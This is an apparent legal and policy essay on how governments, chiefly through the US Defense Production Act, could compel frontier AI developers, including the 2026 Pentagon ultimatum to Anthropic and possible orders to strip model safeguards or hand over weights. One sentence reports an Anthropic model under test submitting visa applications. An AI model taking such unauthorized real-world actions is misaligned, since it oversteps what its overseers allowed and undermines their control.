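# Legal powers that let one government compel all of its frontier AI developers

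## Why the location of AI developers matters

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 there are between six and a dozen, depending on the definition, and nearly all are American or Chinese. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and each has its own owners and its own rules about what its models may do. But each also has to obey the law of the country it works from. If the US government can lawfully give the same order to every American developer, there may be only one centre of power in the country where that order is concerned, and the same goes for China.

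People who fear that one person or group could end up controlling advanced AI care how many rival developers there are. One argument, known as competition as a check, is that rivals limit any single controller of AI because some of them can refuse, expose or counter it. On this view, having several strong developers is safer than having one, even if none of them deserves much trust.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expected governments to get more involved in AI as it became important to armies and economies. One of their scenarios was a US national project that races to build advanced AI, and they left open how such a project would bring in the other developers. By July 2026, Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, was describing governments that already wanted a say in when frontier systems are released and who may use them.

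### Where the developers are

The list of frontier developers changes from month to month. In mid-July 2026, six labs had a model scoring above 50 on the Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Anthropic led with 60, followed by OpenAI (59), Moonshot AI (57), SpaceXAI (54), and Z.ai and Meta (51 each). Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese, and the other four are American. Google was not among the six, but on 28 October Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on a newer version of the index.

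The American frontier AI developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs a short drive south. SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and has its largest data centre in Tennessee. Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, is less clearly American, since it has long-standing ties to London and the research group Epoch AI lists it under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

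The list of Chinese developers is harder to settle. Epoch AI named DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba as six of the country's most notable AI companies. Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance are based in Beijing, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, and MiniMax in Shanghai. Tencent and Xiaomi may also belong on the list, since Fortune (2026) reported that both had models in the top ten at one point in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models. A few developers, including Mistral AI in France, work from other countries, but none of them appeared among July's six.

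Several measures show this concentration. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The frontier is even more concentrated. On Epoch AI's capability index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Moonshot's third place in July is consistent with this, since a model can come close to the leaders without ever taking the lead.

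### What gives a state its hold on a company

Where a company incorporates determines which state's law governs its existence, its directors' duties and the paperwork it has to file. Its other ties to a state are more physical, and incorporation is the easiest to change, at least on paper.

Executives and staff live somewhere. A court can summon them, fine them and in serious cases jail them, and that concentrates the mind in a way that a fine on a large company may not. Staff who are not citizens have a further exposure, because the state also controls their right to stay and, in some cases, what technology they may work on. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American labs at up to 70 percent. (Foreign-born does not mean foreign national. Many of these people will have become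 citizens, so an order aimed at foreign nationals would catch fewer than that figure suggests.)

Data centres are probably AI developers' strongest tie to a country, because they cannot be moved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone was using about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, all American companies. A government with a suitable power could therefore compel these suppliers instead of the developers. SpaceX also leases some of its capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

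According to figures collected in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), Amazon has committed $8 billion to Anthropic and Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI. These developers' main cloud providers are therefore also large shareholders, and they too answer to the US government. Some companies build data centres outside their home country, as Epoch AI notes. Doing so gives the host state power over the company without removing the home state's.

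A government can also put pressure on a developer through its bank accounts and customers. It can collect fines from accounts held in its territory or order a bank to freeze them. It can forbid the developer to sell to a particular buyer, and it is often a large buyer itself.

China has all of these ties and some that the United States mostly lacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention "golden shares", which are small state stakes in leading AI firms. They also describe how Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and Beijing then discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get. If a company turns down better hardware because officials discourage the purchase, the government has fairly firm control over it.

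### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

How much a government can achieve by ordering a developer to act depends on where the model's weights are. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. They are expensive to train, but they are stored as a large file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

Users reach a hosted model over the internet, while its weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The developer can record users' questions and the model's answers, refuse some users, change the model overnight or switch it off. An order to the developer therefore takes effect for every user in the world at once. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its models for 18 days because of the US government.

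The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, and others can run it without the developer's involvement. Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. A government can order a company to stop publishing such models, but the company cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. It also has no records of how strangers use those copies, so an order to disclose such records would produce nothing. US export rules generally don't cover technology that someone has already lawfully published, so the timing of publication matters legally.

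Some governments can still restrict the use of an open-weight model, because the people who run it need chips, and a government can give orders to the operator of the data centre that houses them. The most capable open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure.

Publishing a model's weights also helps governments in one respect. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights can use the model on its own terms, with no vendor able to cut it off. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who relies on developers to refuse, because a company that has published its weights can no longer deny the model to its own government or anyone else.

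A single company may publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others. OpenAI sells access to hosted models, but in August 2025 it also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models and withheld those of others.

### Five things a state can do

Compulsion means making a company act, or stop acting, through an order backed by legal penalties. Pressure means getting a company to comply without a binding order, by threatening to use a legal power or withdraw business. The two can produce the same result, but a company can challenge an order in court, while giving in to pressure usually leaves a judge nothing to rule on.

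A state that wants something from a developer has roughly five ways of going about it:

1. Order production. The state tells a company to make or supply something, ahead of its other work if need be. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA), a statute of 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make General Motors accept and prioritize federal orders for ventilators.

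2. Order disclosure or assistance. The company has to hand over information, or help officials to get it. A search warrant for one customer's messages is the everyday case. A broader demand came in October 2026, when a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported. The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman whom Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, cites. A demand of this kind counts as compulsion only if some law attaches a penalty to ignoring it.

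3. Require a licence. An activity becomes unlawful until the state has approved it. In China every AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it launches, and by the end of 2025 more than 700 large models had completed the filing, by Graylin and Rosenwasser's account. US export licences apply the same idea to technology that goes to foreigners.

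4. Withdraw its business. In February 2026 the US government named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government work. Anthropic went to court over it on 9 March, as Grogan relates.

5. Make a request backed by any of these. In June 2026 Executive Order 14409 set up a review of new models before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser class the review as voluntary and note that the order disclaims licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting framework a de facto licensing system all the same.

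A government can also use one of these powers for a purpose it was not designed for. According to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a member of the task force, vowed in an October 2026 interview to use export controls, among other tools, on AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. Export controls are meant to govern what foreigners receive, but Michael was describing them as a way to influence how American companies behave in general. Such a threat puts pressure on companies even if the government never imposes a licence requirement.

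### Where a US order gets its force

American officials act through several kinds of legal instrument, which news reports tend to confuse. A statute is a law that Congress has passed, and it binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A regulation is a rule that a government agency writes under a statute's authority. It also binds companies, but only within the limits of that authority, and the agency can usually rewrite it without going back to Congress.

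An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials in the executive branch. It can bind a private company only as far as a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power, and the next president can quickly revoke it. An injunction is a court's order to particular parties to do something or to stop, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. Judges can issue one against a company or against officials trying to give the company orders.

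In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman issued an executive order to seize the country's steel mills and prevent a strike. The steel companies won an injunction in federal court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman the power to take the mills. The Defense Production Act (DPA) was already in force, but Truman had not relied on it for the seizure.

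## How the Defense Production Act works

When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, Title II of the Defense Production Act already let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities needed for the war effort. In *Youngstown*, the government admitted that it had not met the conditions in Title II and called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

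Six of the nine justices ruled against Truman, but later judges have relied less on the majority opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against what Congress wants. On that view, a company challenging an order that falls within the DPA has to argue against Congress as well as the president, while an order outside the DPA leaves the president in roughly the same legal position as Truman.

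Congress let Title II expire in 1953. Three other titles went with it, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog: they had covered wage and price ceilings, labour disputes, and consumer and property loans. Titles I, III and VII survive. The Act therefore no longer allows the government to take over a company's property, and officials who use it have to make the company itself do what they want. (A different statute, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces.)

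### Title I: priority, acceptance and allocation

The Act's main powers of compulsion are in Title I. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. § 4511), the president can do three things to promote the national defense:

- Priority: make a company perform a government contract ahead of its other work.
- Compelled acceptance: make anyone he finds capable of performing such a contract accept it.
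- Allocation: decide who gets which materials, services and facilities, how much of them, and on what conditions.

The president can use the priority and acceptance powers to order a company to deliver, but they exclude contracts of employment, so he can't use them to order an engineer to stay in her job.

The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, quotes a definition that covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The president can use the Act without a war or a declared emergency.

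Before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would seriously disrupt that market. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, not for an order that puts the Pentagon ahead of other customers.

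Presidents have used some of the three powers much more than others. Rozenshtein (2026) calls priority the Act's "workhorse" in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Agencies use it regularly in defense purchasing, including for software and IT services. Compelled acceptance has fewer recorded uses. One was during the Vietnam War, when the government used the Act to have chemical companies make the herbicide Agent Orange to a formula the military prescribed.

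The allocation power has the least history of use. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that officials have barely used it since. Baker thinks its wording is the sort that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The main exception came in April 2020, during the pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the power to keep masks and surgical gloves from leaving the country. Because the power has rarely been used, there are few court rulings on it, and a company that received an allocation order today could not confidently predict whether it would win a challenge in court.

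The Commerce Department has written procedures for allocation orders. "Set-asides" make a company reserve capacity for orders that have not yet arrived, "allotments" cap how much of something a company may put to a given use, and "directives" can make a company increase, reduce or stop production. Under the Code of Federal Regulations section *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company generally has to comply with every allocation order it receives and may not charge more for doing so.

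### A rated order from issue to delivery

If the Air Force wants a large block of computing capacity from a cloud company that has promised most of its capacity to other customers, it can send the company a rated order, which the company must put ahead of its other work. The Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System, in 15 C.F.R. Part 700, sets out the procedure for these orders.

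A contracting officer first checks that the purchase supports an approved programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the system, widened the permitted purposes in 2014 to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure.

The officer then gives the order one of the two ratings described in *Subpart 11.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. A DO order takes priority over unrated work, and a DX order, which the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programmes, takes priority over both. The order must include its rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a notice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) supplies the notice's wording, which begins "This is a rated order certified for national defense use".

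The cloud company now has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, according to *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012), GE Aerospace's standard clause for GE's suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept those limits for most orders in 2014. In an emergency, officials can demand an answer within hours.

Under § 700.13, reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a company must usually accept a rated order, whatever other orders it has taken. It may not charge more or set different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it can't deliver by the requested date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It must also reject a DO order that would delay rated work it has already accepted.

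Beyond that, § 700.13(c) lets the company refuse if:

- the buyer won't or can't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment;
- the company doesn't supply the item or perform the service;
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years;
- the buyer is a private business that makes the item itself;
- acceptance would break another Commerce Department rule or order under the Act.

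The listed grounds for refusing an order do not include objecting to what the customer will do with the product. The listed grounds apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", as Rozenshtein puts it, so the department may have ruled out the one a company needs. The ground covering products a company doesn't supply became important in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

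If the cloud company accepts, it delays its other customers' orders as much as it needs to. If it has to buy more servers, it passes the Air Force's rating on to the server maker, which passes it on to its own suppliers, and each has the same duties. The system normally doesn't apply to foreign suppliers, as GE Aerospace notes in its clause, so a chip factory in Taiwan wouldn't be bound by the rating.

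If delivery is delayed, the company must promptly tell the Air Force why and give a new date. Either party can ask the Commerce Department for help, for example when two rated orders compete for the same servers. The company can also request an exemption or file an appeal, but it generally must keep complying while it waits. After delivery, it must keep its records for three years.

### Penalties for refusing and protection for complying

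A company that wilfully refuses a valid order commits a crime. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4513, the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, though the threat of prison might deter its executives. The government's stronger remedy is to ask a court to order compliance under § 4556. If the company defies the court, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines that grow until it complies.

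Under § 4557, a company is also not liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The cloud company's other customers therefore can't recover damages from it for delaying their work, so it can't credibly cite liability to them as a reason to refuse the order.

A company that yields to informal government pressure may get some of the same legal protection as one that receives a binding order. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against an aircraft maker that had delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War. The court held that the trial judge was wrong to disregard delays caused by officials' informal requests to put military work first.

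Veterans sued the makers of Agent Orange over its effects on health. The companies settled, and two of them asked the government to cover their costs. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996). It held that the Defense Production Act gives a company a defence in court but no right to reimbursement if the company pays anyway.

### Title III: money

Title III of the Act lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, which companies can turn down, to expand the production of things that national defense requires. Much of what news reports call "invoking" the Act consists of these offers rather than orders to companies.

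According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. Officials have also begun to buy shares in companies. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite Title III as the legal basis, although the title doesn't explicitly mention buying shares.

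Much of the activity under the Act in 2026 concerned energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the money for these projects came from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025. The Energy Department set aside up to $425 million of it for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. On 22 October President Trump announced that his administration would invoke the Act again, to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

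Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries. The energy projects fit that description, but they are weak evidence about how readily officials would compel anyone, because they were offers of money.

Presidents can compel energy companies too. Title I has a separate clause for orders that would "maximize domestic energy supplies", in the words of the U.S. Code. In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and then Bush used the Act to make gas companies keep supplying a California utility that looked unable to pay its bills.

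### Title VII: information and agreements between competitors

Title VII lets the president demand information from any person, by subpoena if need be, when he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. Anyone who refuses can be fined up to $10,000. Officials must keep most of what they collect confidential.

President Biden applied this power to AI in October 2023, in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to report how they secured their training, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to describe the training itself and give the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had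 to report the clusters to the department.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel such reports. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reporting that September but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans had called the reporting requirement overreach. Title VII covers information that officials need to run the DPA, such as what industry can produce and where shortages may arise. Critics argued that regular safety reports on commercial products had little to do with that purpose when no purchase or shortage was expected. The Biden administration could answer that national defense includes critical infrastructure, and that the Commerce Department had long used the same power to survey whole industries. The legal objection seems reasonable but not decisive,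 and no court ruled on it before the order was revoked.

The order still matters as a precedent. Rozenshtein thinks it weakens any argument by a company that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, though he regards demanding a product under Title I as an enormous step up from demanding reports. The order also covered every American developer above the threshold at once. Revoking it did not remove the underlying power from the statute, so a later president could issue a similar order without a new vote in Congress.

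Competitors normally risk an antitrust case when they coordinate output or share plans, but Title VII lets the president invite them to make a voluntary agreement if he finds conditions that may directly threaten national defense or preparedness for it (50 U.S.C. § 4558). Officials run the meetings and keep a record. The attorney general must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose.

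The Defense Production Act lets companies join voluntary agreements with the government to coordinate with each other, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take within an agreement. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In August 2020, FEMA made one with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies so that they could share information about shortages.

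### Expiry and renewal

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. Congress has never made the main powers permanent and has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that an extension in December 2025 carried them to 30 September 2026. Congress then moved the expiry date to 11 December in section 2004 of a stopgap funding law. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so the Act was still in force when he invoked it in October.

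As of 30 November, Congress had not passed another stopgap funding bill, and legislators were discussing one that would last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The next stopgap would extend the Act again only if Congress included an extension in it.

Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's briefing, explains that agencies can't issue new rated contracts while the Act has lapsed, but existing ones continue. Agencies can arguably keep placing rated orders under existing contracts that leave the quantity open. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again for some weeks in October and November 2025.

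A few provisions never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. They include the protection from liability in § 4557 and the rules on voluntary agreements in § 4558. If Congress missed the December deadline, the government would lose its power to issue new compulsory orders under Title I but could still arrange voluntary agreements among competitors.

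H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, is a bill before Congress that would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by August. In June an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed adding the text of H.R. 7688 to the annual defense bill, while *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed only an extension to 2031. Neither amendment had become law when Congress passed the short extension in September.

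H.R. 7688 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would allow the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, and dozens are usually in force at once, so this restriction may be weaker than it appears. The bill would also limit control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days, and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000.

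Only one part of the bill mentions AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview. That part would create a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies affect national defense, and AI is one of six fields they would have to consider. The subcommittee would have no power to give developers orders.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, tried to add a stronger amendment on 4 March. It would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. In a speech published by his office, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon's Misguided AI Posture* (2026), he argued that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for seeking guardrails.

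The committee rejected the amendment 25 to 16 along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Warren Davidson, a Republican, objected that Congress had not yet worked out its position on AI and should not force one into this bill. Chairman French Hill argued that the Act exists to manage scarcity and worried that the amendment would undercut the government's authority. The amendment would have restricted blacklisting but would not have changed the president's power to issue orders under Title I.

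## What the Defense Production Act could demand of an AI developer

Lawyers were discussing how the Defense Production Act might apply to AI years before anyone tried to use its main powers on an AI company. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon under a usage policy that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein recounts that the Pentagon originally agreed to those terms. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a memo for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

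Under a contract with that wording, the law is the only limit on what the military may do with a model. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Anthropic offered to adapt its usage policy for the Pentagon but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of weapons that fire without human involvement.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday evening to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the other that the military can't do without it. Before the meeting, a defense official had told Axios, "We need them and we need them now." Claude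 was then the only model in use on the Pentagon's classified systems.

Reports differ on what an order would have required. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes a threat to use the software whether or not Anthropic agreed, which might have meant only that the Pentagon would disregard the contract's restrictions. A senior official described a more demanding order to Axios, one that would require Anthropic to adapt the model itself and leave out any safeguards.

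Anthropic refused. According to Lawfare, President Trump announced a ban on its products in government systems that Friday, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk soon afterwards. No order under the Act followed, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, call the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history. That seems too strong, because the government never issued the order. No court has therefore ruled on any of the demands below, so the arguments about them are predictions.

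### Priority access to the existing service

The mildest demand would leave Claude and its terms of use alone and move the Pentagon to the front of the queue.

The Defense Production Act plainly allows the government to put priority ratings on contracts. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) estimated that the Defense Department used them on about 300,000 contracts a year.

A developer with no government contract could argue that one must already exist, because the statute refers to "performance under contracts or orders," but it would probably lose. The same sentence also lets the president "require acceptance" of contracts, and President Obama used similar words in 2012 when he delegated the power to his cabinet. Baker, however, thinks the section can be read either way.

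A priority order gets the government only what other customers get, on the same terms, including the usage policy. That would have been of little use to Hegseth, since Anthropic was already supplying Claude on those terms.

### Access without the usage restrictions

Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon most likely wanted the same Claude without the contractual restrictions. To decide whether the Act allows that, a court would have to settle whether the president can make a company supply a product it doesn't already supply, and whether Claude without those restrictions is such a product.

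Baker found the law unclear on the first point. The statute covers anyone the president finds "capable" of performing a contract, and a company may be capable of making many things it has chosen not to sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take this broad view. However, the Commerce Department's regulation lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Baker thinks that if Congress wants presidents to have this power, it should say so clearly in the statute.

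The pandemic left open whether the Act can compel a company to make a product it doesn't ordinarily make. General Motors and Ford don't ordinarily make ventilators, but each worked with a company that does, and Merck made Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under licence. Officials resolved these cases one at a time, by Baker's account, and never had to defend in court the view that it can.

On the second point, the government would argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, under a different contract. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

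The regulation gives Anthropic some help here too, because a company may reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, though the Commerce Department can override that ground. The government could also rely on the allocation power, under which the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. A company has fewer grounds for refusing an allocation order than a rated order. The company's best reply may be that Congress let presidents set conditions on who gets a scarce service, not remove the seller's own conditions.

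A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could also argue that the Act is for speeding up production of commercial goods, while Anthropic supplies custom software for sensitive government work. This argument looks weak because rated orders for weapons are routine, and weapons aren't sold commercially. It could even backfire, since a company that already tailors its software for the government can't easily claim that it doesn't supply tailored versions.

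Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the issue is contested but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government. The weakest point in Anthropic's case may be that it had offered to adapt its usage policy for the Pentagon, which makes the policy look more like a negotiable term than a fixed part of the product.

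### Retraining to remove safeguards

Deleting a restriction from a contract does not change how a model behaves. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a model may keep refusing them even if the contract allows them. To stop these refusals, the government would have to order the developer to retrain the model.

The government's best textual argument rests on the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. The government could describe retraining as a development service that Anthropic is plainly able to perform. Anthropic would reply that a retrained model is a new product. That reply is stronger here than it was for contract terms, because retraining changes the model's weights and behavior. Courts have also been reluctant to make companies build things at odds with their own products, as when the FBI wanted Apple to write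 software to unlock iPhones, although the FBI was relying on a much less specific statute.

The Act doesn't let the government make researchers stay in their jobs. If enough of them resigned, the company might truthfully say it could no longer perform the order.

#### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to state clearly when it gives the executive branch a power of vast economic or political importance. An agency that bases its claim to such a power on vague or old wording is likely to lose. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

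A company could argue that Congress wrote the DPA for steel and tanks and said nothing about redesigning AI models. The government would answer that the Act is openly a statute for directing the economy, so Congress clearly meant to authorize some compulsion. Both arguments have force, and Rozenshtein seems right to combine them by arguing that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it gets from priority access to an existing product. On that view, the doctrine would hardly affect a rated order for Claude as sold, but it could defeat an order to rebuild it. The government probably couldn't avoid the doctrine just by declaring an emergency, since it had done the same for the tariffs.

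#### Whether forced retraining is compelled speech

The First Amendment stops the government from making people or companies say things they don't believe. If a developer's choices about what its model will and won't say are editorial choices, an order to remove safeguards against mass surveillance would compel the developer to express values it rejects.

The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws limiting how social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression. A developer could argue that training a model involves at least as much judgment as ranking posts, because the developer's staff decide which values the model should have and train it to follow them. It could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create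 wedding websites with a message she opposed.

The government has good replies. Several justices in *Moody* doubted how far the protection extends. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. A model's answers are even further from human choice, since nobody at the company picks them. Few people would take a targeting report on a classified network to be Anthropic's opinion, and the government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court let Congress make law schools give military recruiters equal access, partly because students could tell that the schools didn't endorse the recruiters' message.

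The speech argument is probably strongest against an order to write new training material that expresses a particular view, and weakest against an order that only stops a model from refusing to sort satellite images. Even if a court accepted the argument, the government could still argue that its need justified the burden on speech.

### Delivery of the weights

In June 2026 Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The published text doesn't mention the DPA or model weights, but keeping a copy of the weights on government computers would be an obvious way to meet the requirement.

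To demand a copy of a model's weights, the government could use the Act's definition of "materials", which covers products and the technical information needed to use them. It would argue that a file of weights is either a product or such information, and that copying the file costs the company almost nothing.

A developer that sells only hosted access can argue that its weights are an "item not supplied", since it has never supplied them to customers. The regulation also exempts things that a company makes only for its own use and hasn't sold for two years, which fits a closed model's weights quite well. OpenAI couldn't make these arguments about gpt-oss-120b, because it has published the weights, but the government wouldn't need an order to get them.

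A broader objection is that permanently handing over the weights looks like requisition, and Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953. The government would say that it was buying a copy and that the company kept the original. That answer is fair but incomplete, because much of the value of closed weights comes from nobody else having them.

Price would be another problem. Baker notes that nothing in the Act requires companies to accept less than fair market value, but that it is unclear how to determine that value in an emergency. Frontier model weights have no established price. A developer could bring a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. A successful claim would normally get the company money rather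 than restore its exclusive control.

The new-product objection seems about as strong here as it is against retraining, but the government would gain more by winning. With the weights and enough skilled staff, it could retrain and run the model without the developer's help. It would then not need to compel the company's engineers, so the compelled speech argument would mostly no longer apply.

### Allocation of computing power

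The government could take the computing power that AI developers need instead of demanding anything from the developers themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a government project might take over so much of the country's computing resources that other companies couldn't carry out frontier training runs. This would resemble a ban, and perhaps nationalization, although shareholders would still own the companies.

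For developers that rent their hardware, the orders would go to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The Act would protect a cloud company from damages if it broke its contract with OpenAI to comply, so OpenAI would have to challenge the order rather than seek damages from the company.

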